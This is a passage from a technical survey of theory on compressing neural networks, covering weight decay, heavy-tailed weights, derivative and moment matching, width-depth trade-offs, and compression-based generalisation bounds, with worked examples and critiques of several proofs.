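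Weight decay causes this by leaving a small error on the training examples. A balanced neuron grows only if its output, scaled to incoming weights of length 1, correlates with this error strongly enough to outweigh the penalty. Otherwise it shrinks. Neurons also turn towards directions where the correlation is strongest, and in this one-dimensional setting there are at most 4N such directions. Xu and colleagues prove only parts of this process, under assumptions suggested by their experiments, so they have not fully proved that training ends in a narrow network.

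Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, prove more about where training ends, for inputs with any number of coordinates. They study networks with one hidden layer, trained with weight decay and added Gaussian noise. As the width goes to infinity and the noise then goes to zero, the neurons' incoming weights and biases settle on at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane can divide the training inputs. P can be very large, because when the inputs have at least as many coordinates as there are examples, every division may be possible, and P then doubles with each further example.

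We can merge neurons whose weight vectors, with biases included, point in the same direction, as in the earlier example of a rank-two layer. The merged network computes the same function on every input, so this is a much stronger kind of compression than one that only preserves the outputs on N examples.

### Heavy-tailed weights

Another explanation, which does not require weight decay, is that training can produce weights with a heavy-tailed distribution. In such a distribution, the probability of a value above x falls only like x^(−α), with a tail index α below 2, so the variance is infinite and a few very large values dominate the sum of squares. Earlier work proved that stochastic gradient descent can produce such weights in linear regression, and that larger steps or smaller batches make the tails heavier.

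*Heavy Tails in SGD and Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Barsbey, Sefidgaran and colleagues, 2021) assumes that in deep networks, too, the weights in each layer become independent draws from one heavy-tailed distribution as the layers widen and training continues. The paper acknowledges that this may not always hold.

Under this assumption, they prove that if we keep any fixed fraction of a matrix's columns, choosing the longest, the relative error in the weights approaches zero as the layer gets wider. Each column holds one neuron's outgoing weights, so deleting columns narrows the layer.

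The required width depends heavily on α. Suppose a column is longer than x with probability x^(−α), for x ≥ 1, and we keep the longest 10% of columns. Typical values are roughly as follows.

| Tail index | Relative error with 1,000 neurons | Width for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7% | 550 |
| 1.5 | 32% | 900,000 |
| 1.9 | 52% | 10²¹ |

Barsbey and colleagues measured average tail indices mostly between 1.8 and 2, so the theorem says little about layers of realistic width.

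A small relative error in the weights also does not guarantee a small error in the output. The relative error falls as the layer widens because the longest columns keep growing, while the typical removed column stays the same size. Barsbey and colleagues bound the change in the output, but their bound grows with a power of the norm of all the weights, and heavy tails make that norm large.

In the paper's experiments, networks with heavier tails kept more of their accuracy when single weights or small singular values were removed. Removing 3 × 3 filters from convolutional networks gave similar results. For fully connected networks with layers of 2,048 neurons, the paper calls the results of structured pruning underwhelming. The networks with the lightest tails also had the lowest test accuracy, although step sizes and batch sizes differed between networks and may have affected accuracy in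 other ways.

Barsbey and colleagues also prove a bound on the compressed network's generalisation gap. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of the fraction of weights kept. For their network with 19 million weights, keeping 10% would still give a bound of at least 27, or 2,700%.

### Adding the heavy tails on purpose

In *Implicit Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks Trained with Heavy-Tailed SGD*, Wan, Barsbey and colleagues (2024) replace the assumption by adding heavy-tailed noise to the weights at every training step. For one hidden layer with fixed outgoing weights and a smooth, bounded activation, they prove that the neurons' weight vectors become nearly independent as the layer widens and that the noise makes them heavy-tailed. Keeping only the longest vectors then gives a small relative error, as before. The theorem doesn't give the width required.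 It is stated for a fixed number of steps, but the proof works only if the training time (steps times step size) is fixed, because a fixed number of ever smaller steps would add almost no noise.

The proof removes the unverified assumption, but deleting 90% of the neurons can still change the output by an amount that doesn't shrink with width. This network's output is the average of the neurons' outputs, each of which is bounded, so a few neurons with very long weight vectors can't dominate the average even if they dominate the norm.

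Wan and colleagues also prove that adding Gaussian noise instead does not make networks compressible in this sense. Liang and colleagues also use Gaussian noise, but their result is compatible with this one because the neurons in their networks line up under weight decay, so we can merge them even if none is short enough to delete.

In experiments on ReLU networks with trained outgoing weights, Wan and colleagues measured how much of the weight matrix they could remove while keeping 90% of its squared norm.

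| Data and width | Tail index of the noise | Share removed | Accuracy before pruning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5,000 | No noise | 10.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| MNIST, 5,000 | 1.9 | 23.8% | 95.4% | 94.9% |
| MNIST, 5,000 | 1.75 | 40.6% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | No noise | 11.6% | 56.7% | 56.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 1.9 | 30.3% | 52.6% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 1.75 | 49.7% | 51.6% | 51.5% |

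If all columns had the same length, the share removed would be 10%. Ordinary training gave a share close to 10%, so it produced little of the inequality between neurons that the theory requires. The added noise did produce this inequality, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by four to five percentage points before any pruning.

### Why a network may need to start wide

*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) shows that a network can need far more width to find a solution than to store it, so training a narrow network from the start may fail even when training a wide one ends in a narrow solution. Its main example is sparse parity, where each input has D coordinates equal to +1 or −1 and the correct output is the product of k of them. Once we know which k coordinates matter, a number of neurons proportional to k is enough, however large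 D is.

To discover those coordinates, training has to detect them in its gradients. Singh and colleagues let each gradient entry be wrong by up to τ and measure the effective width, which is the number of dimensions needed to approximate all the neurons' outputs. By their sharpest measure, which ignores the signs of the incoming weights, the effective width at the start must be of order

D^(k−1) τ²,

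up to logarithmic factors. For k = 3 and D = 100, this is 10,000τ². Below this level, all the gradient entries can appear to be zero, and the first layer never starts to learn.

The result covers an idealised model of training with one hidden layer, and the experiments use at most 11 coordinates. The result does not show how to compress the network after training. Under the formula, though, a narrow network can still learn the target if its gradients are precise enough. Averaging over n fresh examples reduces τ² in proportion to 1/n, so a network with a tenth of the effective width would need about ten times as many examples.

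## Matching derivatives to get a width that does not depend on the original

The compression guarantees so far rely on favourable weights or activations, while Wang and colleagues rely instead on the network having few inputs. In a network with two inputs, a layer of 1,000 neurons computes 1,000 functions of the same two numbers. If polynomials of degree at most ten approximate all of them closely, then 66 of the neurons can nearly reproduce the rest, because every such polynomial is a weighted sum of the same 66 products of powers of the two inputs.

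The theorem covers plain feedforward networks with analytic activations, which equal a convergent power series near each point. The sigmoid, tanh and GELU are analytic, but the ReLU is not. The method keeps some of the original neurons in each layer, changes their outgoing weights and leaves the depth unchanged. It uses no data, and the theorem limits the error on every input in a bounded region. For a fixed network with d inputs, the compressed width grows like (log 1/ε)^d as the permitted error ε shrinks, whereas the width from random sampling grows like 1/ε².

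### Four neurons reduced to three

Take a layer with one input x and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the activation e^z. Let the incoming weights be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and all outgoing weights 1. The output is

y(x) = 1 + e^(0.1x) + e^(0.2x) + e^(0.3x).

At x = 0, a neuron with incoming weight w has value 1, first derivative w and second derivative w². For the 0.2 neuron these are (1, 0.2, 0.04), which is a weighted sum of the same three numbers for the other neurons:

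(1, 0.2, 0.04) = −⅓ (1, 0, 0) + 1 (1, 0.1, 0.01) + ⅓ (1, 0.3, 0.09).

We can therefore delete the 0.2 neuron and change the other outgoing weights to ⅔, 2 and 4⅓ − 3 = 1⅓. The old and new outputs have the same value, slope and curvature at x = 0, and they differ by (e^(0.1x) − 1)³/3. This difference is 0.0004 at x = 1, where the output is 4.68, and 1.7 at x = 10, where the output is 31.

For d inputs, the method matches all partial derivatives up to order k. Their number, counting the value itself, is

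D_k = (d + k)! / (d! k!).

With two inputs and k = 2, D_k is 6: the value, two first derivatives and three second derivatives.

The method puts these numbers in a matrix with one column per neuron and one row per derivative. The matrix has rank at most D_k, so at most D_k of its columns are linearly independent. The method keeps the neurons with those columns and writes every other column as a linear combination of them. It then multiplies each deleted neuron's outgoing weights by the coefficients of its combination and adds the results to the kept neurons' outgoing weights. The coefficients don't depend on the outgoing weights, so the same ones work for every neuron in the next layer.

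The rank can be well below D_k. In a first hidden layer of sigmoid neurons without biases, all even-order derivatives from the second onwards are zero at the origin. For two inputs and k = 10, this leaves at most 31 independent columns instead of 66.

### From derivatives at zero to a whole region

Matching derivatives at one point controls the error elsewhere only if the power series converges fast enough. Suppose all inputs have length at most R, and the series for each neuron's output converges for all inputs shorter than ρ, including inputs with complex coordinates. The theorem requires R to be less than ρ.

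A function's behaviour at complex inputs determines where its Taylor series converges, even for real inputs. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is smooth for every real z, but it becomes infinite at z = πi, so its series around zero converges only for |z| < π. If a first-layer sigmoid neuron has no bias and its incoming weight vector has length 2, its ρ is therefore π/2, or about 1.57.

Choose a number ρ₀ between R and ρ, and let M be the largest absolute value that any neuron can reach on complex inputs of length at most ρ₀. By Cauchy's inequality, the terms of degree n in a neuron's series add up to at most M(R/ρ₀)^n. Summing over all degrees above k gives

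remainder ≤ M × ρ₀/(ρ₀ − R) × (R/ρ₀)^(k+1).

The terms up to degree k are the same before and after compression, so the error comes only from the remainders, each multiplied by an outgoing weight. The row sum of a neuron in the next layer is the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights. If the largest row sum is V before compression and V′ after it, the error is at most (V + V′) times the remainder above. With R/ρ₀ = ½, matching one more order of derivatives halves the remainder.

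### Choosing the neurons by the largest determinant

The choice of neurons affects V′. If we delete the 0.3 neuron in the example instead of the 0.2 one, the proportions are 1, −3 and 3, and the new outgoing weights are 2, −2 and 4. Their absolute values add up to 8 instead of 4, and the error is three times as large.

Wang and colleagues avoid such large proportions by choosing the square block of the matrix with the largest absolute determinant. By Cramer's rule, each proportion is the determinant of the chosen block with one column replaced, divided by the determinant of the chosen block. Replacing a column can't give a larger absolute determinant, so no proportion exceeds 1 in absolute value. In the example, the determinant for the neurons 0, 0.1 and 0.3 is three times that for 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

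Each deleted neuron therefore adds at most the size of its own outgoing weight to each kept neuron's. With at most D_k kept neurons, V′ is at most D_k × V, which gives

error ≤ (1 + D_k) × C × (R/ρ₀)^(k+1), where C = V M ρ₀/(ρ₀ − R).

An exhaustive search for the largest determinant is impossible in practice because there are about 10¹⁰⁵ ways to choose 66 neurons from 1,024. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues use pivoted QR, a standard routine that adds one column at a time, always the one that the earlier choices explain least. It is fast but doesn't guarantee small proportions.

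The proof doesn't need the exhaustive search, because it only compares determinants that differ in one column. We could start from the QR choice and swap columns until no swap raises the determinant by more than 1%. Every proportion would then be at most 1.01, so the bound would hardly change. Calculating the derivatives would still take a lot of compute, since their number grows quickly with the number of inputs.

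### How many neurons the bound requires

Let C = 10 and R/ρ₀ = ½. With two inputs, an error of 0.01 requires k = 17, which means at most 171 neurons. Reducing the error to 0.0001 requires k = 24, which means at most 325 neurons. This hundredfold reduction in error takes less than twice as many neurons, compared with 10,000 times as many under the bound for random sampling.

With ten inputs and the same constants, an error of 0.01 requires k = 44 and about 24 billion neurons. The general formula for small errors is

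width ≤ order of (1/d!) × (ln(2C/ε) / ln(ρ₀/R))^d,

so the number of inputs is the power to which the logarithm is raised. The table gives D_k for several cases.

| Inputs | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 21 | 66 |
| 10 | 66 | 3,003 | 184,756 |
| 50 | 1,326 | 3,478,761 | 75 billion |

For CIFAR-10 images, matching only first derivatives can leave a layer with up to 3,073 neurons, and matching second derivatives can leave up to 4.7 million. The layer gets narrower only if it originally had more neurons than the rank of the derivative matrix.

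The relevant dimension can be smaller than the number of input coordinates. If all inputs lie exactly on a smooth curve, such as the points (t, t²), we can treat the network as a function of t alone. An earlier layer with only three neurons has a similar effect, because everything after it is a function of three numbers. In both cases the theorem's other conditions must hold in the new coordinates.

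Common image collections have an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 10 to 50. Wang and colleagues use this range to suggest that matching five derivatives might one day justify widths between a thousand and a few million. But the theorem requires the data to lie exactly on a low-dimensional surface, and real images lie only near one. Extending the theorem to cover them is an open problem.

### Compressing from the last layer to the first

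Compressing a hidden layer can raise the row sums of its outgoing matrix by a factor of D_k, and this matrix is also the incoming matrix of the next hidden layer.

If we compress from first to last, each layer may therefore have much larger incoming weights by the time we reach it. This reduces the layer's radius ρ, and if ρ falls below R, the theorem no longer applies. If we compress from last to first, the matrix with the larger weights belongs to a layer we have already compressed. The layers before the current one are unchanged, and its outgoing matrix can only have lost rows, so the constants ρ, M and V are no worse than in the original network.

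An error in an early layer can still grow on its way to the output. Wang and colleagues limit this growth by multiplying the largest row sums of the later matrices by the Lipschitz constants of the activations. If Λ is an upper limit on the growth from any layer, each of the L − 1 hidden layers may have an error of

ε / ((L − 1)Λ),

and the total error is then at most ε. This step needs an activation with a limited Lipschitz constant, which excludes e^z.

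Λ depends on the compressed matrices, which makes the choice of D_k circular. A larger Λ reduces the error permitted in each layer. This requires a larger D_k, which allows larger row sums and therefore a larger Λ. The cycle ends because D_k grows only like a power of log Λ, which Λ eventually outgrows. For a fixed network, the extra growth doesn't change the exponent d in the width.

It can still remove the guaranteed saving at realistic widths. Suppose a network has two inputs, four hidden layers, R/ρ₀ = ½ and original row sums of 1, and that 66 neurons would be enough for a single layer whose error reached the output without growing. Once we allow for the growth of the row sums in three later matrices and split the error among four layers, the bound requires k = 47 and 1,176 neurons per layer.

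### Large weights in the narrow network

The theorem does not usefully bound the Frobenius or spectral norms of the weight matrices after compression. The first matrix only loses rows, so neither of its norms can increase, but the weights in every later matrix can become much larger.

For example, a row of 1,024 weights, each equal to 1/32, has length 1 but a row sum of 32. The theorem allows each of the 66 weights left after compression to be as large as 32, so the row could have length 32√66, or about 260. If every row grew by this factor, the Frobenius norm would too, and a generalisation bound that multiplies the norms of several layers would be useless.

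Sometimes only the balance between matrices changes. If a layer consists of 1,024 identical neurons, each with incoming weights of length 1 and an outgoing weight of 1/32, the method replaces them with one neuron whose outgoing weight is 32. The Frobenius norm of the outgoing matrix rises from 1 to 32, while the norm of the incoming matrix falls from 32 to 1. We could rebalance the weights afterwards if the neurons were ReLUs, but not if they were sigmoids, because rescaling a sigmoid neuron's incoming weights would change the function.

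Neither Maurey's sampling nor Ongie and Parhi's construction increases the product of the Frobenius norms of the two weight matrices next to a layer. Derivative matching does not guarantee this, but it controls the error over the whole input region, which we need in order to transfer a generalisation bound from the narrower network to the original.

### Experiments with random and trained networks

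Wang and colleagues first tested a single layer of 2,048 neurons with random weights and three inputs. On inputs of length at most 1, the error fell to about 10⁻⁶, the limit of single-precision arithmetic, by around k = 5, which keeps 56 neurons. The error also fell steadily on inputs of length up to 4.

They then compressed a random network with two inputs, two outputs and four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. Cutting every hidden layer to 66 neurons reduced the number of weights from 3.1 million to about 13,000. With GELU, the error on inputs of length at most 1 was below 10⁻⁷. With the sigmoid, the error reached the limit of numerical precision by about k = 2, or six neurons per layer. The theory covers only compressing the layers from last to first, but compressing them from first to last worked as well.

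These random networks are easy cases. If six neurons per layer are enough, the network's output is almost a quadratic function of its two inputs, and such a function doesn't need 1,024 neurons.

The test on trained networks is therefore more informative. Five sigmoid networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons learned the function

sin(2x₁) + ½ cos(3x₂) + ¼ x₁x₂

on the unit disc. Wang and colleagues compressed them without further training and looked for the smallest width at which the mean squared error on new points was at most 5% above the original's.

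| Network | Smallest width that met the target | Reduction in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 58-fold |
| 2 | 21 | 523-fold |
| 3 | 36 | 188-fold |
| 4 | 28 | 304-fold |
| 5 | 21 | 523-fold |

The median width after compression was 28, with 304 times fewer parameters than the original. At width 66, the median of the largest differences found between the original and compressed outputs was 0.0023, while the originals' root-mean-square error was about 0.016.

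Before training, the largest difference for the same networks was about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, so training made them much harder to compress. With random sampling, the untrained network is typically the one that is hard to compress, because the sum of its weight products is large. Derivative matching depends instead on how complicated the network's function is, and training made that function more complicated.

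The theorem did not apply to any of the trained networks. In the second hidden layer, the radius R of the inputs was at least 3.3 times the permitted ρ. The first layer narrowly met the condition, with ρ between 1.05 and 1.28 for R = 1. Even at ρ = 1.28, the bound at 66 neurons would be more than four times the constant C, which is too large to be useful. The experiment shows that the method can work far outside the conditions of its guarantee, at least for a smooth function of two variables. It does not compare the compressed networks with networks of 28 neurons per layer trained from scratch.

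### Whether the original width really drops out

The formula for the compressed width does not explicitly include the original width, but its constants can depend on the original width. Wang and colleagues say this and claim the result only for one fixed network at a time, not that a single compressed width works for a family of ever wider networks.

Growth in the row sum V has little effect, because the number of orders of derivatives to match depends on the logarithm of V. If the weights have the usual random size of about 1/√h, V is about 26 at a width h of 1,024 and about 800 at a width of one million. With R/ρ₀ = ½, this increase requires matching about five more orders of derivatives.

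The radius condition is a more serious problem. For layers after the first, the theorem multiplies the input length, the length of the layer's longest incoming weight vector and the largest factor by which the preceding layers stretch small changes in the input. For a sigmoid network this product must stay below π. Suppose there are two inputs of total length at most 1, and random weights with variance one over the number of incoming connections. The first matrix then has a spectral norm of about √(h/2) + 1, and the slope of the sigmoid at zero is ¼. The second layer's incoming weight vectors have length about 1, so the condition requires

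(√(h/2) + 1)/4 < π,

which fails once the first hidden layer has more than about 270 neurons. Beyond that width the theorem guarantees nothing for the second layer, unless the input region shrinks as the network widens.

GELU never becomes infinite, so it always meets the condition. But for imaginary inputs iy it grows about as fast as e^(y²/2). By the same estimate, y can be of order √h, so the logarithm of M can grow in proportion to h. The required k then also grows in proportion to h, and the guaranteed width grows like h^d. For two or more inputs, that bound eventually exceeds the original width.

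Both calculations are pessimistic because they assume that a neuron's incoming weights line up with the direction that the earlier layers stretch most, which random weights rarely do. In the sigmoid example at width 1,024, the worst-case slope is about 5.9, but a typical second-layer neuron has a slope of about ¼. This may explain why the method works where the theorem fails. A bound based on the actual neurons might be much better than one based on all weight vectors of the same length.

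The constants must also grow if a family of analytic networks approximates a function with a kink. Suppose the networks approximate the ReLU of one input coordinate to within ε. Any polynomial of degree k has an error of at least a constant divided by k in approximating the ReLU, but by the theorem each network is within C(R/ρ₀)^(k+1) of such a polynomial. Both can hold only if log C grows at least in proportion to 1/ε. Halving ε then roughly squares C, and the width guaranteed by the theorem grows like (1/ε)^d instead of (log 1/ε)^d.

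Replacing the ReLU with a smooth version doesn't avoid the problem. The function ln(1 + e^(rz))/r approaches the ReLU as r grows, but its Taylor series around zero converges only for |z| < π/r, which is about 0.31 when r = 10. Sample complexity bounds for smooth activations similarly become much worse as the activation approaches the ReLU.

### Whether a smaller power of the logarithm is possible

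Wang and colleagues argue that the exponent d comes from the functions themselves and not from their method. Suppose we approximate all analytic functions of d variables, with a given limit on their size over a complex region, by weighted sums of the same N functions. The smallest possible worst-case error shrinks like exp(−cN^(1/d)) for a constant c. An error of ε therefore requires N to be of order (log 1/ε)^d, the same power as in the compression theorem. Bandtlow and Nivoche (2019) give an exact formula for c in *New solution of a problem of Kolmogorov on width asymptotics*.

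A second argument is based on counting bits. Describing an arbitrary function from this class to accuracy ε takes about (log 1/ε)^(d+1) bits, so if each parameter of a network takes about log(1/ε) bits, the network must have about (log 1/ε)^d parameters.

This supports the exponent for networks with one hidden layer, whose parameter count is proportional to their width. In a deeper network, the number of parameters in the matrix between two hidden layers grows as the square of the width. The bit count would then allow a width of order (log 1/ε)^(d/2), so it does not rule out a theorem with a smaller exponent.

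Both arguments also concern a whole class of functions, while the compression theorem concerns a single network, which may compute something much simpler. To prove that the exponent is necessary, one would have to show that such networks can compute a similarly rich class of functions.

No lower bound on width alone can hold for every analytic activation. *Elementary superexpressive activations* (Yarotsky, 2021) cites a theorem by Maiorov and Pinkus, who constructed an increasing, analytic, sigmoid-shaped activation. A network with this activation, d inputs and two hidden layers can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy using 6d + 3 neurons in the second layer, each receiving signals from 3d neurons in the first. For two inputs, that is 15 neurons with six incoming signals each. Yarotsky also proves that most activations used in practice lack this property, so a lower bound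 for the ordinary sigmoid remains possible.

Networks of fixed size can need enormous weights to reach high accuracy. *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of fixed depth that approximate functions with limited smoothness. The best possible error for a network of width N with no parameter larger than T depends on N² log(NT), up to constants. The paper constructs an activation that achieves this error. Halving the width without losing accuracy then requires raising T to roughly its fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. A useful lower bound on the compressed width would therefore also have to limit the size or precision of the weights.

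### Matching the weights instead of the derivatives

Derivative matching grew out of a method for networks with one hidden layer. In *A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) treat each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its incoming and outgoing weights. With d inputs and q outputs, each point has m = d + q coordinates. The network's output depends only on the collection of points, not on their order.

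The method groups neighbouring points into clusters. Within each cluster, it keeps a few points and gives them positive multiplicities that preserve all moments up to order k, meaning the sums of products of up to k coordinates. By a theorem of Tchakaloff, (m + k)!/(m! k!) points per cluster are enough. Points in a cluster are close together, so the unmatched higher-order terms are small.

For a layer of h neurons, the compressed width is of order (log(h/ε))^m, so it still depends on the original width. Wang, Luo and colleagues prove that this rate is the best possible for a method that must work for every smooth function of the points that does not depend on their order. Derivative matching does better because it preserves only the function the layer computes, which has d inputs.

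The difference is large when the next layer is wide. With two inputs and 1,024 outputs, m is 1,026. Matching moments up to order 2 can then take 527,878 points, while matching derivatives up to order 2 takes six neurons. The older method therefore cannot usefully compress a hidden layer between two other wide layers.

Matching moments can, however, preserve the norms of the weight matrices. With ReLU neurons, we can multiply both the incoming and the outgoing weights of each kept neuron by the square root of its multiplicity. If the method matches second moments, this rescaling keeps the singular values of both matrices exactly the same, and therefore also their Frobenius and spectral norms. The error theorem excludes the ReLU, although the method also worked on ReLU networks in experiments.

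Wang, Luo and colleagues also use moment matching before training, to prove a stronger version of the lottery ticket hypothesis for networks with one hidden layer. The hypothesis holds that a large network contains a small one that can be trained alone to similar accuracy. In the stronger version, the small network's predictions stay close to the large one's after the same training. The proof assumes that the trained network's output is an analytic function of the initial weights, and it requires training to divide each neuron's gradient by that neuron's multiplicity.

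In one test, they compressed a random network from 10,000 neurons to 1,000 before training. During training, the compressed network's error followed the large network's almost exactly, while the error of a network made from 1,000 randomly selected neurons did not. For deep networks, they leave open how narrow the layers can be. Derivative matching does not answer this, because it preserves the function a network currently computes but not how that function would change during training.

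### Making a network narrow by making it deeper

Networks can be much narrower if they can also be deeper. *The Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) proves that width n + 4 is enough for a ReLU network with n inputs to approximate any integrable function, given enough layers, but width n is not.

*Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar trade-off between width and depth for smooth functions. For a function of d inputs, a network with width proportional to M^d and depth of order log M gives the same accuracy as one with fixed width and depth proportional to M^d, where a larger M means a smaller error.

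A network can replace width with depth by computing hidden neurons one after another instead of side by side, while carrying the input and a running total forward. *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) uses this idea to reproduce any ReLU network exactly. If the original has two inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, the new network has width 6 and depth 2,002. The new depth grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers in the original, because the new network has to recompute early neurons many times.

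They avoid this growth by giving up exactness. The narrow network packs all the values in a layer of the original into the digits of a single number, then extracts them one at a time to compute the next layer. For d inputs, a width of 5d or 10, whichever is larger, is enough. If the original has width n and L layers, the narrow network's depth is of order n²L², up to logarithmic factors.

This construction makes the network larger, increasing the number of parameters by a factor of about L, again up to logarithms. The approximation can fail on a small fraction of inputs, because extracting digits requires discontinuous steps, which a continuous function can only approximate. The weights can also be exponentially large in n and L, and keeping them below 2 multiplies the number of parameters by a further factor of about nL.

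Narrowing certain ReLU networks requires some extra depth. Pu and colleagues construct networks of width 2k² and depth 3 that no network with bounded weights, width k^1.5 and depth k + 2 can approximate to arbitrary accuracy. For k = 100, there are networks of width 20,000 and depth 3 that no network with bounded weights, width 1,000 and depth 102 can approximate to arbitrary accuracy.

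## Carrying the bound from the compressed network back to the original

Generalisation bounds based on compression usually cover only the compressed network, and a constructed example shows why. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, all in the positive class, and the sign of a network's output gives its predicted class. The compressed network g outputs 1 everywhere. The original network f outputs −1 almost everywhere, but has a narrow spike that reaches 1 at each of the 50,000 training inputs, so it matches g on the training data and misclassifies almost every new input. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can produce each spike with three neurons.

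The two networks agree exactly on the training inputs. Since g has a single parameter, the counting theorem guarantees with 99% confidence that its error is at most about 1%. But if the spikes together cover less than 0.1% of the interval, f misclassifies more than 99.9% of new inputs. Outputs on the training inputs cannot distinguish f from a network that outputs 1 everywhere. To transfer the bound to f, we need to know more about f, or about how the two networks compare on other inputs.

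### Bounding the difference between the two networks

Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression Based Bound for Non-Compressed Network*, restrict the set of networks that f can come from. They split the original's generalisation gap into two parts:

gap of f = gap of g + (gap of f − gap of g).

The compressed network comes from a small set, so standard methods bound its generalisation gap. The part in brackets is the generalisation gap of the difference between the two networks' losses. If we bounded it by the complexity of the whole set containing f, we would lose the benefit of compression.

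They avoid this with local Rademacher complexity, which considers only functions whose root-mean-square value on new data is at most r. These functions fit random labels less well. For linear functions with p adjustable weights, the local complexity is at most r√(p/m), where m is the number of training examples. With p = 1,000 and m = 50,000, the bound is 0.14 at r = 1 and 0.014 at r = 0.1.

Compression makes f and g close on the training inputs, but the local complexity requires them to be close on new data. A further step shows that, with high probability, all pairs of networks from the two sets satisfy

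mean squared difference on new data ≤ 2 × (mean squared difference on the training inputs + r*²).

The number r* depends on the local complexity of the differences. It is of order √(p/m) for the linear functions above. In the spike example, the difference is 0 on the training inputs and 2 almost everywhere else. Any set that contains such networks therefore has r* of at least about 1.4, and the theorem gives no useful bound.

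The theorem assumes a network with one output, clipped to lie between −M and M, and a loss with Lipschitz constant 1. If f and g have a root-mean-square difference of at most r̂ on the training inputs, then with probability at least 1 − 3e^(−t)

true loss of f ≤ training loss of f + 2 × (complexity of the compressed set) + √(2Mt/m) + bias term.

Up to a constant, the bias term is the sum of the local complexity at radius r = √(2(r̂² + r*²)), r√(t/m) and (1 + tM)/m. The printed theorem puts the square on the wrong side of the condition on r̂, but its proof uses the version given here.

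A bound for g includes r̂ in full, because g may fit the training data worse than f. The bound for f uses g only as an intermediate step, so r̂ is divided by √m everywhere except in the local complexity. With 50,000 examples, an r̂ of 0.1 then contributes about 0.0004 outside the local complexity, instead of 0.1.

If f can be any network of its width, its full number of parameters reappears through the local complexity. Suzuki and colleagues therefore assume that the weight matrices are nearly low-rank, with the j-th singular value at most V₀ j^(−α) for some α above ½. For L matrices with spectral norms at most S and inputs of length at most B, the main term in the gap is then of order

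√( L × (sum of the widths) × (2LV₀S^(L−1)B)^(1/α) / m ),

ignoring logarithms. Parameter counting gives √(L × number of weights / m). For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, with α = V₀ = S = B = 1, the two formulas give 6.3 and 45. Both are vacuous, and with V₀ = S = 2 the first rises to about 200.

The dependence on width is weaker if the eigenvalues of each layer's activation covariance matrix also fall like j^(−β), because spectral pruning can then narrow the layers. With α = 1 and β = 4, the sum of the widths enters the main term with power ½ instead of 1, so 10,000 neurons contribute a factor of 100 instead of 10,000. But another term is of order L² × (stable rank) × √(ln³m / m), which is about 16 for ten layers even at stable rank 1. Suzuki and colleagues suspect that the factor L² comes from their proof rather than the networks.

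### Compression that works at every input

*Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) requires the compression to work on every input, not just on the training set. The compression algorithm makes random choices that are independent of the data. For any network f and any fixed input x, the compressed output must be within ε|f(x)| of f(x) for all but a fraction 1/m of the random choices. For each random choice, the set of possible compressed networks must be finite.

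Random sampling can meet this condition. Suppose the output is a weighted average of functions from a fixed finite list, each with values between −1 and 1. If we draw 2 ln(2m)/ε² of them, with probabilities equal to their weights, then at any given input the average of the draws is within ε of the original output with probability at least 1 − 1/m. This absolute error is the framework's measure when there is a single output. Grønlund and colleagues use this sampling argument to rederive a known bound for boosting, which combines many simple classifiers by a weighted vote.

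The proof compares the original and compressed networks on both new examples and the training examples. It divides each margin by the length of the output vector.

1. If f misclassifies a new example, nearly every random choice gives a compressed network with a margin of at most 4ε on it. The true error of f is therefore at most about the average, over random choices, of the compressed network's true margin error at 4ε.
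2. For nearly every random choice, the counting argument bounds this margin error by its value on the training examples plus a small term.
3. On a training example where f has a margin above 8ε, the compressed network nearly always has a margin above 4ε.

Let E be the training margin error of f at level γ. Setting ε = γ/8 gives

true error of f ≤ E + order of (√(EΔ) + Δ), where Δ = log(number of candidates × m/δ) / m

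and δ is the permitted failure probability. If no training example has a margin below γ, only Δ remains. The usual counting bound would contain √Δ, which is 0.2 when Δ is 0.04. The spike example does not meet the conditions, because g differs from f at almost every input.

To extend the noise-stability bound of Arora and colleagues, the framework must also handle 2L + 1 quantities measured on the data, namely two cushions for each layer and the activation contraction. Grønlund and colleagues define each quantity at a single input and require compression to work only on inputs where all of them are within chosen limits. They take the limits from the training set and round them so that a union bound can cover every combination. For ten layers, this rounding adds only about 0.005 to Δ. Up to constants and logarithms, the resulting Δ is the square of the gap in Arora and colleagues' bound, plus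 a small term for the failure probability. The interlayer smoothness must again be at least 3L on the training inputs.

However, the proof has a gap. It requires the measured quantities to stay within their limits on most new inputs as well as the training inputs. Checking the training inputs would be enough to show this if f had been fixed in advance, but f was trained on those same inputs.

The spike example shows that the general theorem fails as stated. Let the only measured quantity at x be 0 if the network outputs 1 there, and 1 otherwise. The compression replaces the network with g if the limit is below 1, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This meets all the conditions, because g agrees with f wherever the quantity is 0. The theorem would then imply that f has an error of order 0.05%, although f is wrong almost everywhere. The bound for ReLU networks may still hold, but the proof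 does not establish it for a trained network. The version of the theorem without measured quantities is unaffected.

We can close the gap by checking the cushions, contraction and smoothness on unlabelled inputs that training did not use, since these properties don't depend on labels. If 1,000 such inputs all stay within the limits, we can be 99% confident that at most 0.46% of new inputs exceed them, and we add that share to the bound.

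### Measuring agreement on further inputs

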